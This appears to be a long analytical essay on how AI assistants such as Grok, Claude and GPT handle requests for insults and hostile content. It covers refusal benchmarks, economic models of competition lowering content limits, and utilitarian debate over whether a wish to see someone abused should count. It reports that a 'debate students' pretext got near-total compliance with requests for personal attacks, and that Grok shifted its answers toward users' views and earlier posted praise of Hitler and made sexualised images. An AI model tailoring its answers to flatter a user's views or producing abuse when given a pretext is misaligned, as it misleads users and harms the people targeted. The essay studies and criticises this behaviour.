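| Hermes 4, reasoning mode | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

Nous designed the refusal test and its own model scored highest, so its lead over Grok deserves some suspicion. But the company had no obvious reason to favor Grok, which scored about twice as high as Gemini and more than four times as high as GPT-5. The marketing of both products was therefore accurate about refusals. However, the prompts cover every sort of request that models decline, so the scores don't isolate insults or measure how nasty the answers were.

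*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to measuring hostility. It tested whether four models would answer a claim with a deliberately bad argument: a personal attack on the person making it, an accusation about something else, or a change of subject. The 80 claims ranged from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat". Kanke put each claim into 15 prompts and ran each prompt five times per model. Two other models judged the 23,990 usable answers. Only the personal attacks could count as hostile output, and they were aimed at an invented opponent called Jordan Ivanov. The example given is mild, dismissing Jordan's opinion because Jordan never followed soccer.

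The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, under four of the seven framings and overall.

| How the user framed the request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| For a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With a stated wish to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| As examples for debate students | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
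| All requests | 47.3 | 52.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek both refused almost nothing, although DeepSeek's maker doesn't sell it as outspoken. So a company can ship a model that writes personal attacks on request without advertising that it does, and buyers can't tell from the marketing which models will write them.

Claude and GPT refused most plain requests for a personal attack but accepted most of the others. Kanke notes that this may be partly because only the personal attacks named an opponent. When the user claimed to be collecting examples for students, however, both models complied almost every time. For mild insults like these, the practical difference between Grok and its stricter rivals is that the rivals' users need a pretext. That still matters on a social network, where many people act on impulse, but the difference is smaller than the bottom row of the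 table suggests.

Researchers appear to have done the least comparative testing on the products that promise insults most openly. Kanke ran all four models without a system prompt, but Grok's reply bot, its Unhinged voice mode and Bad Rudi all depend on system prompts. No published benchmark appears to compare them with rivals, and the same goes for Gab's Arya and for Venice.

### Who challenges antisemitic claims?

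The best-known ranking comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its report *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, released on 28 January 2026, summarises more than 25,000 chats that ADL researchers held between August and October 2025. They wrote prompts to resemble those of average users, not of people trying to cause trouble, and used five formats: survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. They covered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist claims in each format, and both people and AI models assessed the answers.

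Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford'* reported that Claude scored highest, with 80 points out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21. The article names the other models tested as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, but doesn't specify the version of Grok. It was probably Grok 4, which xAI had released that July.

ADL awarded points for whether a model could "detect and educate against harmful or false theories", so Grok's score of 21 doesn't mean that four in five of its answers were antisemitic. An assistant that faithfully summarises an antisemitic pamphlet without comment scores badly, even if it adds no hostility of its own. On average, all six models did worst at summaries, which suggests that they tend to summarise a text without judging its claims.

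Grok's results varied sharply by format. It had a perfect score on survey questions about anti-Jewish claims and a nearly perfect one on anti-Zionist claims, yet it scored zero on five of the 15 combinations of format and subject. Grok could evidently recognise antisemitism when asked about it directly, but it failed to object when similar material appeared in a looser task. The zero scores included answers that "validated rather than countered biased narratives", according to ADL, as quoted by Gizmodo. Such answers are closer to hostile output, although the prompts had supplied the claims.

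There are two reasons to be careful with the ranking. People disagree about how much anti-Zionism is antisemitic, and ADL's view on this affects a third of the subject matter. ADL has also quarrelled with Musk, who accused it of trying to kill Twitter, although it defended him in 2025 over a gesture that many took for a Nazi salute. Neither point easily explains a 59-point gap, and the scores on survey questions don't suggest that the assessors were determined to fail Grok. The ranking is decent evidence that Grok pushed back less than its rivals in autumn 2025, though ADL warns that the results reflect the time of testing and might differ now.

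A later study, ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all did worse in Persian than in English. ADL gave them eight prompts in both languages between 9 and 30 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, and collected 800 answers. Several prompts were leading. One, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026), asked whether the United States was "acting as a puppet for Zionists". Another asked whether American behaviour had been "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian. In Persian, the assistants usually treated this as a question of political science. Gemini replied that analysts prefer to speak of national interests and strategy.

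Most of these failures were evasions, not attacks on Jews. Grok stood out for its poor sources, which included a Star Trek fan account on X and an account that seemed to impersonate Iran's Ayatollah. ADL's study compared languages and did not rank the assistants, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Grok's last place. It does show that a polite assistant's restraint can depend partly on being prompted in English. Almost all the other comparisons used English prompts, so they may make the stricter companies' assistants look better than they are.

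### Does an outspoken product answer more?

xAI has sold Grok since 2023 as an assistant that takes on what others avoid. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, published in September, tested six systems on political questions, where that promise ought to be easy to see. In each conversation a scripted user first revealed a political outlook through small talk, then asked something like "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. With 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and outlook, there were 7,500 in all. Two AI models classified each answer and scored its position from 0 to 10, and they agreed on 94 per cent of the classifications. Timoneda counted any reply that took no view of its own as a refusal, including a balanced account of both sides.

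By that standard, Grok was not outspoken about abortion. In July 2026, Grok 4.3 refused 85 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent when the user had revealed nothing. GPT-5.5 was the most forthcoming system, although OpenAI tells its models to have no political agenda.

| System | Abortion answers that took no position |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% |
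| Grok 4.3 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% |

This only seems to contradict Kanke's result for the same version of Grok, because the two studies measured different things. Grok 4.3 would write almost any bad argument a user asked for, but it seldom gave its own opinion on a contested subject. xAI's promise of fewer refusals holds for tasks but largely fails for frank opinions, at least on abortion.

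Grok 4.3 did not refuse any prompts about Nazism and condemned the movement in every scored answer, with the highest possible score, even when the user had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. The other five systems did much the same. This is a good result for xAI a year after "MechaHitler", but it is limited evidence about whether a similar episode could happen again. Timoneda tested Grok through the API, without a thread full of extremists or the reply bot's instructions. Grok had also behaved normally in private chat on 8 July 2025 while the reply bot was praising Hitler.

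Grok did stand out for how far it shifted its answers towards climate sceptics. It scored 9.6 with users who had revealed no views, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. For strong sceptics the average fell to 6.8, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptical users took their side outright. No other system's average for strong sceptics fell below 9.4, though Gemma often declined to answer them. Agreeing with a climate sceptic is not hostile, but the same tendency to follow the user produced many of the toxic replies on X, so it would probably matter when the user is a bigot. Of these tests, only Timoneda's test of Nazism comes close to that case, and Grok held firm in it.

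Timoneda also compared the July conversations with Grok 4.3 to conversations saved from Grok 3 in February 2026, which used the same abortion script. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first question and the first press. When pressed a second time, it gave a position to 56 per cent of strongly liberal users and 68 per cent of moderately liberal ones. Its positions matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals, near full legality, and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily, giving one to 34 per cent of strong liberals at the first question and, by the second press, to 62 per cent of moderate conservatives and 32 per cent of strong ones. It no longer agreed with liberals, who got answers slightly on the restrictive side of the middle, but its answers to strong conservatives were still close to their own view, at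 0.8.

The newer Grok answered more often when first asked, and its answers moved to the right. This shift doesn't show in a simple average that counts refusals as the midpoint, which gives the two versions 5.1 and 4.7. However, only GPT-5.5 judged both versions, some averages depend on a handful of answers, and outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change. A more conservative position on abortion also isn't hostility towards anyone.

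Such results also go out of date quickly. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, and xAI had released Grok 4.7 by September 2026, so even the newest scores are for a model the company has replaced.

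## Why might competition lower content floors, and would that be a loss?

*Competitive erosion* occurs when companies lower their content floors because rivals with lower floors take their customers, or might. The term doesn't cover floors that are low because of an owner's tastes or a lack of effort.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument about safety testing. When one company tests less to launch sooner, the others come under pressure to do the same, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, without any of them getting ahead. It cites the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content as a harm that healthy competition failed to prevent. People harmed by an addictive feed can at least stop using it, but the target of a hostile output usually isn't a customer and so can't respond by cancelling a subscription.

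### The argument and the objections to it

Competition might lower content floors because some customers want an assistant with fewer limits and would switch to a company that offers one. That company would escape most of the resulting harm, because the harm falls on the people its assistant targets. Its rivals would then have to lower their own floors or lose the business.

Some customers clearly want fewer limits, but the argument depends on customers wanting hostile output in particular, not franker answers or erotica. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, cite a Morning Consult survey in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted social networks to remove hate speech, such as posts with racial or religious slurs, while 66 per cent wanted them to remove depictions of sexual acts. These figures suggest that fewer people want abuse than want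 sexual content. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that even a tenth of users is a large market, and that the respondents were thinking of other people's posts, which they would have to see, not of what an assistant writes for them alone. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against demand for a bot that posts hostile replies publicly than against demand for a hostile private chat.

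It is less certain that these customers would switch. People also choose an assistant for its accuracy or price, or because an employer pays for it. Someone who wants a vulgar roast once a month can open Grok for that and do everything else in ChatGPT, in which case OpenAI loses very little. The keenest customers may have left already, since they can download an uncensored model and run it themselves. But consumer assistants cost little or nothing to try, so even a weak preference could lead people to switch.

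The claim that the seller escapes the harm is standard in economics, where a cost to outsiders is called an externality. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (Solferino, 2026) models a social network whose profit depends on how much hate speech circulates, and a government that taxes the network for amplifying it. In the model, the tax makes the network pay for a social cost it would otherwise ignore, and reduces both the hate speech and the harm to victims.

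Even without such a tax, real sellers face some penalties for the harm their assistants do. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that Grok's harsher modes could bring enforcement action and put off users and advertisers. Suppliers can also penalize sellers. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied three "Alt-Tech" social networks after Google tightened its app store's rules on violent threats and misinformation in 2022, and found that a company in Google's position can change what people post on other companies' networks. But most of these penalties depend on somebody noticing the harm, so sellers are more likely to escape them when the harm happens in private chats.

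The last step, that rivals must match a lower floor, has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that a newcomer with few customers, as xAI was when it launched Grok, would be the first to drop a floor. But the comparison is limited, because unsafe development in the game was faster and let a player catch up, whereas permission to insult people doesn't make an assistant more capable. It helps a company that is behind only with customers who want insults, and a rival could respond by advertising its restraint instead.

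### A race, a stable floor or a niche

Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn 50 with a content floor in place. If one drops its floor alone, it takes 10 from the other, but dropping costs it an amount c in lawsuits and lost buyers. If both drop their floors, neither takes customers from the other, and each still bears its own cost c.

If B keeps its floor, A earns 50 by keeping its own and 60 − c by dropping it, where c is A's cost of dropping. If B drops its floor, A earns 40 by keeping its own and 50 − c by dropping it. Either way, dropping changes A's earnings by 10 − c, so A drops its floor if c is less than 10 and keeps it if c is more. B faces the same calculation with its own cost.

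| Cost to A | Cost to B | Result | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Both drop: a race | 45 | 45 |
| 15 | 15 | Both keep: a stable floor | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 15 | A drops, B keeps: a niche | 55 | 40 |

In the race, each company makes its best available choice, and both end up 5 worse off than if they had kept their floors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, includes a similar dilemma about criminal misuse. The safety chief of a fictional AI company must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them, while a competitor faces the same choice. The company does best if it alone loosens them, because it wins profitable customers while the competitor's safeguards still block many criminals, and worst if it alone stays strict.

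In the niche, B loses 10 when A drops its floor, but B does better to keep its own, because dropping it too would leave B with 35. Competition then produces one permissive assistant without lowering anyone else's floor. A law requiring floors would raise both companies' earnings from 45 to 50 in the race. In the niche, it would help B and cost A 5, so A would probably fight it.

In the example, A's best choice depends only on A's own cost, so in the race each company would have dropped its floor whatever the other did. This also exposes a weakness in the idea that rivals must match each other, because one company's move can cause another's only if it changes what the other stands to gain or lose.

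When one company drops its content floor, the other could become more or less likely to follow. Suppose two companies each earn 50, and one that drops its floor alone takes customers worth 10 from the other. Dropping costs 12 for a company that does it alone but 6 for each once both have, because the public has grown used to it. Neither company would go first for profit, since it would earn 48 instead of 50. But if one dropped its floor for some other reason, the other would earn 44 by following and only 40 by holding out. An owner with strong views about "woke" assistants could therefore lead both companies to drop their floors when profit alone would not have. Now suppose the cost is 5 for both, but the customers who moved have settled in, and a company that follows wins back only 4 of the 10. It would earn 39 by following and 40 by holding out, so it keeps its floor, and the less filtered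 assistant remains a niche product even though both companies face the same cost.

Competition has eroded content floors only if at least one company lowered its floor because of what another did or might do. The fact that two companies have low floors is not enough to show this.

### What models of content moderation add

The example simply assumes that 10 changes hands. In some economists' models of social networks, the gain or loss from moderation depends on what users and advertisers want. The commercial trade-offs are similar for AI assistants, although an assistant's maker supplies the hostile text itself, whereas these models concern posts that users write.

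In Liu and colleagues' model, users range from 0 to 1 in how extreme their opinions are, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The network picks a cut-off and removes everything above it. To take numbers that fit their formula, suppose users care only about reading, and a feed with nothing objectionable in it is worth 0.32 to each of them. Without moderation, everyone below 0.6 finds the network too unpleasant to join, which leaves it with the most extreme 40 per cent. With a cut-off at 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth but everyone else joins, so its audience doubles to 80 per cent.

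A floor can therefore attract more customers than it drives away. A company that drops its floor then loses business to the one that keeps it, even before counting c. In the model, this happens only if users care more about what they read than about what they post. People must also see one another's material. On X, a user who never asks Grok for an insult may still see insults that others requested, and may leave because of them. In private chat, nobody has to read other people's requests, so a floor does less for customers who don't want abuse. By this reasoning, competition should threaten floors more in private apps than in public threads.

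*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) describes a "market for rules", in which users pick the network whose moderation suits them. Competition can loosen or tighten rules, because a newcomer can challenge an established network either by admitting people that network has banned or by moderating more strictly to attract those who dislike the speech there.

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) offers the most direct support for the idea that competition erodes moderation. It models two identical networks funded by advertising. Advertisers lose reputation when their ads appear near unsafe content, and users find ads annoying. When competition increases because users can switch networks more easily, both networks moderate less if users enjoy unsafe content, and also if users mildly dislike it. The second result occurs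 because moderation attracts advertisers and the extra ads annoy users, so a network at risk of losing users may decide that more moderation isn't worth it.

Competition raises moderation only when users' dislike of unsafe content exceeds λγ/2, where λ is the advertisers' loss from each unit of unsafe content and γ is the annoyance of each ad. If λ is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, the dislike has to exceed 0.1. If ads didn't annoy anyone, γ would be zero and the result would depend only on whether users liked or disliked the content. That version is probably closer to an assistant without ads, while the original model is closer to the reply bot, which posts on a network that sells advertising.

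*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant network and a weaker rival that each choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. Only some users, the careful ones, consider the harm to themselves when they choose a network. When they leave for the rival, the dominant network has only careless users left and shows them as much harmful content as it can. If the dominant network's advantage is large enough, users are better off under competition than under a monopoly when most of them are careful, but worse off when the share of careful users is intermediate.

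In that model, careful users restrain the networks by protecting themselves. That doesn't work for hostile output, since even a perfectly careful user loses nothing when the assistant insults somebody else. To restrain the assistant's maker, users would have to leave because they cared about the person insulted.

Rendo's *Excessive Content Moderation* comes closest to the niche case. It models a mainstream network that sells advertising and a fringe one that doesn't moderate. As the mainstream network tightens its rules, some users move to the fringe and take their extreme content with them. When people strongly prefer to be where others are, the mainstream network's most profitable policy is stricter than the one that is best for society. For assistants, this would mean that a strict floor at one company moves some abuse elsewhere without preventing it. But moving also puts the abuser at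 a disadvantage, because a tirade from an obscure app doesn't appear under the target's own post, as a reply from @grok does.

Madio and Quinn also show that whether a network moderates too much or too little depends on the moral choice of whether to count users' enjoyment of unsafe content as part of society's total gain. They calculate the gain both ways, with the network behaving identically each time. If they leave the enjoyment out, the network moderates too little unless advertisers stand to lose a lot. If they include it, the network is more likely to be moderating too much.

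### Should a wish for abuse count?

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up its effects on everyone's welfare, which many of them define as the satisfaction of people's wishes. If someone wants to see a stranger humiliated and does, a utilitarian has to decide whether to count that satisfaction.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews Amartya Sen's comparison of two societies in which one person gains at another's expense. In one, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen assumes that each person is exactly as well off in one society as in the other. Anyone who judges societies only by how well off people are must therefore call the two equally good, which almost nobody believes.

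Some utilitarians have defended counting cruel pleasures. J.J.C. Smart argued that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that people loathe sadism because of the harm sadists do, which utilitarians already count. R.M. Hare argued that actual cruel wishes are never strong enough to outweigh the suffering they would cause, so utilitarianism will not justify atrocities in practice. Chang answers that the wishes don't need to be strong if enough people share them. A public reply bot makes this a practical problem, because thousands of people can each get a little amusement from the humiliation of one person.

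The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, refused to count such wishes in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (reprinted 1982). He began from a principle he called preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for that person. He allowed for error by distinguishing two kinds of preference. People's "manifest" preferences are those their behaviour reveals, including ones that come from false beliefs or anger. Their "true" preferences are those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. This correction already discounts many requests for abuse, since people often make them in anger.

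A calm and well-informed person can still be cruel, so Harsanyi went further and excluded even true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He held that people's moral duties to one another come from general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. On his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

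Smart's position suggests an objection to Harsanyi, who shows that nobody has to help a sadist but not that the sadist's pleasure is worthless once it exists. Another problem is where to draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate interests. Harsanyi admitted this in a note, where he wrote that a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward and left it for another occasion. Resentment is a hard case because it can be justified, as it may be for an employee who asks for a savage poem about a boss who stole wages.

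The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin classified preferences by what they are about instead of the feeling behind them. A *personal preference* is about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and an *external preference* is about what other people get. In his example, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this would improve the applicant's own chances, which is personal, or out of contempt for them, which is external. Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism counts only personal preferences. Otherwise, a person's share would depend partly on how much others respect or like them, and widely despised people would lose out twice. He called this double counting.

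H.L.A. Hart replied that the exclusion is undercounting, since it ignores something some people sincerely want. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes its own conclusion, and Dworkin later said he had meant it as a summary of his argument. The argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism rests on weighing everyone's preferences equally, so a utilitarian can't treat the denial of that principle as just another taste to satisfy. Chang points out that this covers only people with a political or moral theory, not somebody who simply enjoys watching a stranger squirm.

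Dworkin's rule also excludes too much. It rejects kindness along with malice, because a wish that others do well is external too. Chang adds that Dworkin would even ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, so in principle a planner should discourage it. Chang instead counts wishes about how to live one's own life, even morally motivated ones, and excludes wishes about how others should fare. He bases this exclusion on equal concern for everyone, which applies to cruelty with or without a theory behind it.

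But Dworkin didn't define a "good", a problem that Chang raises in a note and that matters a great deal for insults. If the word covers any satisfaction, every external preference becomes personal, and a user who asks Grok to degrade a stranger can claim to want only a laugh. One rough test is whether an invented target would do. Someone who would be just as happy with a joke about a fictional politician mainly wants to be amused. If the joke has to be about a real woman, and she has to see it, the wish is about her. Many requests won't fit neatly into either category.

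Robert Goodin, a political theorist, called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He distinguished output filters, which rule out certain decisions whatever people want, from input filters, which leave certain wishes out of the calculation. Legal rights are mostly output filters, and a content floor resembles one because it blocks a reply however badly the user wants it. Goodin thought output filters were not enough. In his view, a government that weighs people's wish to degrade someone disrespects that person by treating the wish as a reason, even if it then refuses the wish because of a right.

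Goodin tried to justify the filtering by people's own wishes rather than an outside standard. Some people have cruel impulses they wish they didn't have, and ignoring those impulses respects the deeper wish. People may also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does, and most users who enjoy a pile-on would hate to be its target. He also argued that sadists implicitly want public policy to respect their victims' dignity, because humiliating a person is satisfying only if others recognise the victim as a person.

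These justifications don't apply to everyone. An unrepentant bully has no deeper wish to respect, and an anonymous user who never expects to be a target gains little from mutual restraint. The argument about sadists is ingenious but weak, since a sadist can want society to respect a victim's dignity in general and still want an exception. For such people, Goodin has to fall back on Harsanyi's point that we satisfy people's wishes out of sympathy, which doesn't support cruelty. That seems the best ground for excluding plainly malicious wishes, though it doesn't settle which wishes those are.

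### Adding up the niche case

In the niche case, whether the total is a gain or a loss depends on whether the wish for abuse counts. Company A's gain of 10 is company B's loss, so the two cancel out. Suppose that the users who wanted abuse get satisfaction worth 12, the targets suffer harm worth 6, and A pays its cost of 5. The total is 12 − 6 − 5 = +1 if the wish for abuse counts and −6 − 5 = −11 if it doesn't.

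The numbers are invented, and adding money to satisfaction and distress is questionable. Part of the 5 might also be compensation to targets, which would be another transfer and not a loss. If 2 of the 5 were compensation, the totals would be +3 and −9.

Giving the wish less weight doesn't avoid the problem. The total is positive only if the 12 counts at more than eleven-twelfths of its value, so even a modest discount produces a loss. But at any weight above zero, a large enough crowd can reverse the result. At one-tenth weight, the users' satisfaction would have to exceed 110, which takes a little over nine times as many equally satisfied users if the harm and the cost stay the same. Chang gives this reason for excluding external preferences entirely.

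The moral question may matter less in a race. If B also drops its floor and the same users get the same abuse from one company or the other, satisfaction stays at 12 and harm at 6, but the cost doubles to 10. The total is then −4, even if the wish counts in full. The total could be different if the race brought in many new users.

### A roast, a private insult and a public reply

The totals also depend on who the target is and who sees the abuse. In the table, the user's satisfaction is 12 in the three cases where a user asked for the abuse and zero where nobody did. The seller's cost is 5 throughout, though it would probably be lower in private. An insult is assumed to do no harm if the target has agreed to it or never learns of it.

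| Case | Harm to target | Total if wishes for abuse count | Total if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a roast of themselves | 0 | +7 | +7 |
| User asks for an insult to someone else and keeps it private | 0 | +7 | −5 |
| User asks for a public reply that abuses a stranger | 6 | +1 | −11 |
| Assistant abuses a stranger publicly, unasked | 6 | −11 | −11 |

A user's wish to be roasted is a personal preference, so it counts on every view. Granting it is also consistent with John Stuart Mill's principle, which Chang quotes, that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Harsanyi would add that a person in despair who asks an assistant for abuse may be expressing a manifest preference that isn't a true one. A company would then have good reason to refuse. A roast can also stray from the user to other targets, such as the user's mother or religion.

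The private insult is harder to judge. Someone who asks for a tirade about a colleague, reads it and deletes it may mostly want relief from anger, which is a personal preference. If the user wants the colleague degraded, Dworkin and Harsanyi would give that wish no weight. But this only removes a reason to satisfy the wish and isn't a reason to ban the insult. The −5 in the table is a loss to the seller, who can choose to accept it. Smart imagined a sadist alone in the universe who takes pleasure in falsely believing that others are in torment, and saw nothing bad in that pleasure. An insult resembles this case as long as it stays private. If users forwarded one in three insults to the target and each of those did harm worth 6, the average harm per insult would be 2. Insults to whole groups may also do harm without reaching anyone in the group, if they harden the user's contempt.

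A public reply insulting a stranger is the hardest kind to defend. The user could have asked in private, so choosing a public thread suggests that they want the target or an audience to see the insult. A utilitarian who counts all satisfaction may still find a net benefit, which grows with every amused onlooker. Someone who excludes external preferences, meaning preferences about what happens to other people, has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

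Consistency also requires excluding some objections to abuse. If bystanders are upset only because other people enjoy crude jokes, their wish to stop the jokes is an external preference too, and the 6 must not include it. Dworkin used his theory to defend free expression against majorities with that kind of wish. Not every harsh public reply is malicious, either. Citizens have a personal interest in hearing criticism of those who govern them, which supports mocking a prime minister's record but not abusing an unknown woman for her surname.

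Unrequested abuse satisfies no user's request, so the total is −11 whichever view one takes. Some onlookers may enjoy it, as Andrew Torba did in July 2025, but a seller can't defend it by appealing to customers' freedom to get what they ask for. Customers who want to choose their own targets don't gain from it either. But a company that lowers its floor to serve them may produce more unrequested abuse as a side effect of a looser system prompt or a missing filter. That harm also belongs in the calculation for requested abuse, where any added harm greater than 1 turns the small gain into a loss.

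## Does permissiveness pay?

In the two-company example, a company profits from dropping its content floor if the customers it wins bring in more money than the resulting lawsuits and lost buyers cost it. xAI is the only seller of a permissive assistant with enough public records to attempt that comparison, largely because SpaceX had to disclose its finances before it sold shares in June 2026. Use of Grok grew while xAI was loosening its limits, and the costs that outsiders can count have been small for a company of this size. But new models, publicity and sexual content explain the growth at least as well as hostile output does, and there is very little direct evidence that people will pay for hostility.

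### The push for popularity

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account of xAI's motives. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI.

After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, pressing staff to make Grok more popular. He repeatedly promoted a metric in meetings called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend conversing with the chatbot. A companion that keeps someone talking for hours scores higher on this metric than an assistant that quickly answers a question. xAI's instructions for its companions were also suited to prolonging conversations. The company told one companion, Ani, to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to shout expletives when jealous. It told another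 to ask a fun question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

xAI also relaxed its rules on sexual content. It had originally advised staff to skip such material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 the advice had changed. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of the requests to "undress" someone. Another said that the team working on speech recognition regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The company had earlier asked its data workers to sign a waiver accepting that they would see offensive and disturbing material.

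Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, while those at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

Many of these sources are anonymous and some may have left on bad terms, but the Post obtained the waiver and the companions' instructions, which support their account. The Post's reporting connects sexual content with the pursuit of users fairly directly. It has much less about insults, and that evidence suggests they reflect Musk's taste. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with him, recalled that he would message engineers to make Grok more "based". A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. An owner with that view might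 keep content standards low even if doing so lost money.

### Downloads and users

From 1 to 19 January 2026, while users were having Grok undress women in images on X, the app's average daily downloads worldwide were 72 per cent higher than over the same days in December, according to figures from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. The app also entered the top ten in Apple's ranking of free apps, where it had been dozens of places below ChatGPT.

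The image craze probably brought in some users, given the timing, but other things may also have contributed. The scandal put Grok in the news around the world, and Musk was promoting a new model. In December, X had built the image-editing tools into the social network for anyone with an account. People also install apps on the new phones they get at Christmas, which could raise the January figure for any popular assistant. The Christmas effect can't be the whole explanation, because it would have lifted Grok's rivals too and left its ranking about the same.

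People could use the public reply bot without the app. When X began charging for the bot's image tools, the app stayed free, so some of the new downloads probably came from X users who already used Grok and wanted to make images for free.

In July 2025, xAI released a better model and a more permissive product within a week of each other, which allows a rough comparison. According to estimates published by TechCrunch from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, Grok's daily revenue from iPhone users more than quadrupled in the two days after Grok 4 came out on 9 July, from about $99,000 to about $419,000. When the companions came out on 14 July, downloads rose by about 40 per cent but revenue by only about 9 per cent, according to the same estimates.

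This comparison favours Grok 4 for reasons unrelated to demand. xAI introduced a $300-a-month subscription alongside the model, while iPhone users could try the companions without paying. Still, the companions seem to have attracted more curious users than paying ones. The figures can't show how Grok's praise of Hitler affected demand, because it came the day before Grok 4's release and appeared on X, where people could read it without downloading anything.

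Counts of regular users are better evidence than downloads, since many people open a new app only once. SpaceX reported that about 89 million people used Grok's AI features in the 30 days to 31 December 2025 and about 117 million in the 30 days to 31 March 2026, a rise of almost a third in one quarter. The count includes anyone with a registered account who used a Grok feature at least once, on X or in Grok itself, so it doesn't separate occasional users from devoted subscribers. For scale, OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

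Grok had 28 million more users in March than in December, even though X had by then restricted the reply bot's image tools. If the main attraction had been the ability to digitally undress strangers, many of the people who arrived in January should have left. SpaceX gave no figures for January or February, so users could have peaked and then partly declined, and the app remained less restricted than X. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of whether a stricter limit drove Grok's users away, and there is no sign that it did.

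More recent figures mostly concern a different product. In August 2026 xAI launched Grok Bot, an agent that browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices, and is separate from the reply bot on X. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, twice as many as in September. Musk told analysts it was the fastest growth of any product he had seen. In November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* still used the March count for Grok's total audience.

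### Where the money comes from

Revenue from SpaceX's AI segment has risen sharply, but the segment includes Grok, advertising and subscriptions on X and, increasingly, rent that other companies pay for SpaceX's data centres. The table draws on SpaceX's filing and later earnings reports.

| Quarter | AI revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $813 million | Hitler posts, Grok 4, companions, Spicy mode |
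| January–March 2026 | $818 million | Height of the image craze, then new limits |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Computing deal with Anthropic |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | More computing leases, Grok Bot |

Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that the second-quarter figure rose 247 per cent from the year before. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the next jump to computing leases, Grok, and the purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Gizmodo. Three months at that rate come to $3.75 billion, about half of the third quarter's $7.56 billion in AI revenue. That total is therefore not good evidence that permissiveness pays, because much of it appears to come from the maker of one of the stricter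 assistants.

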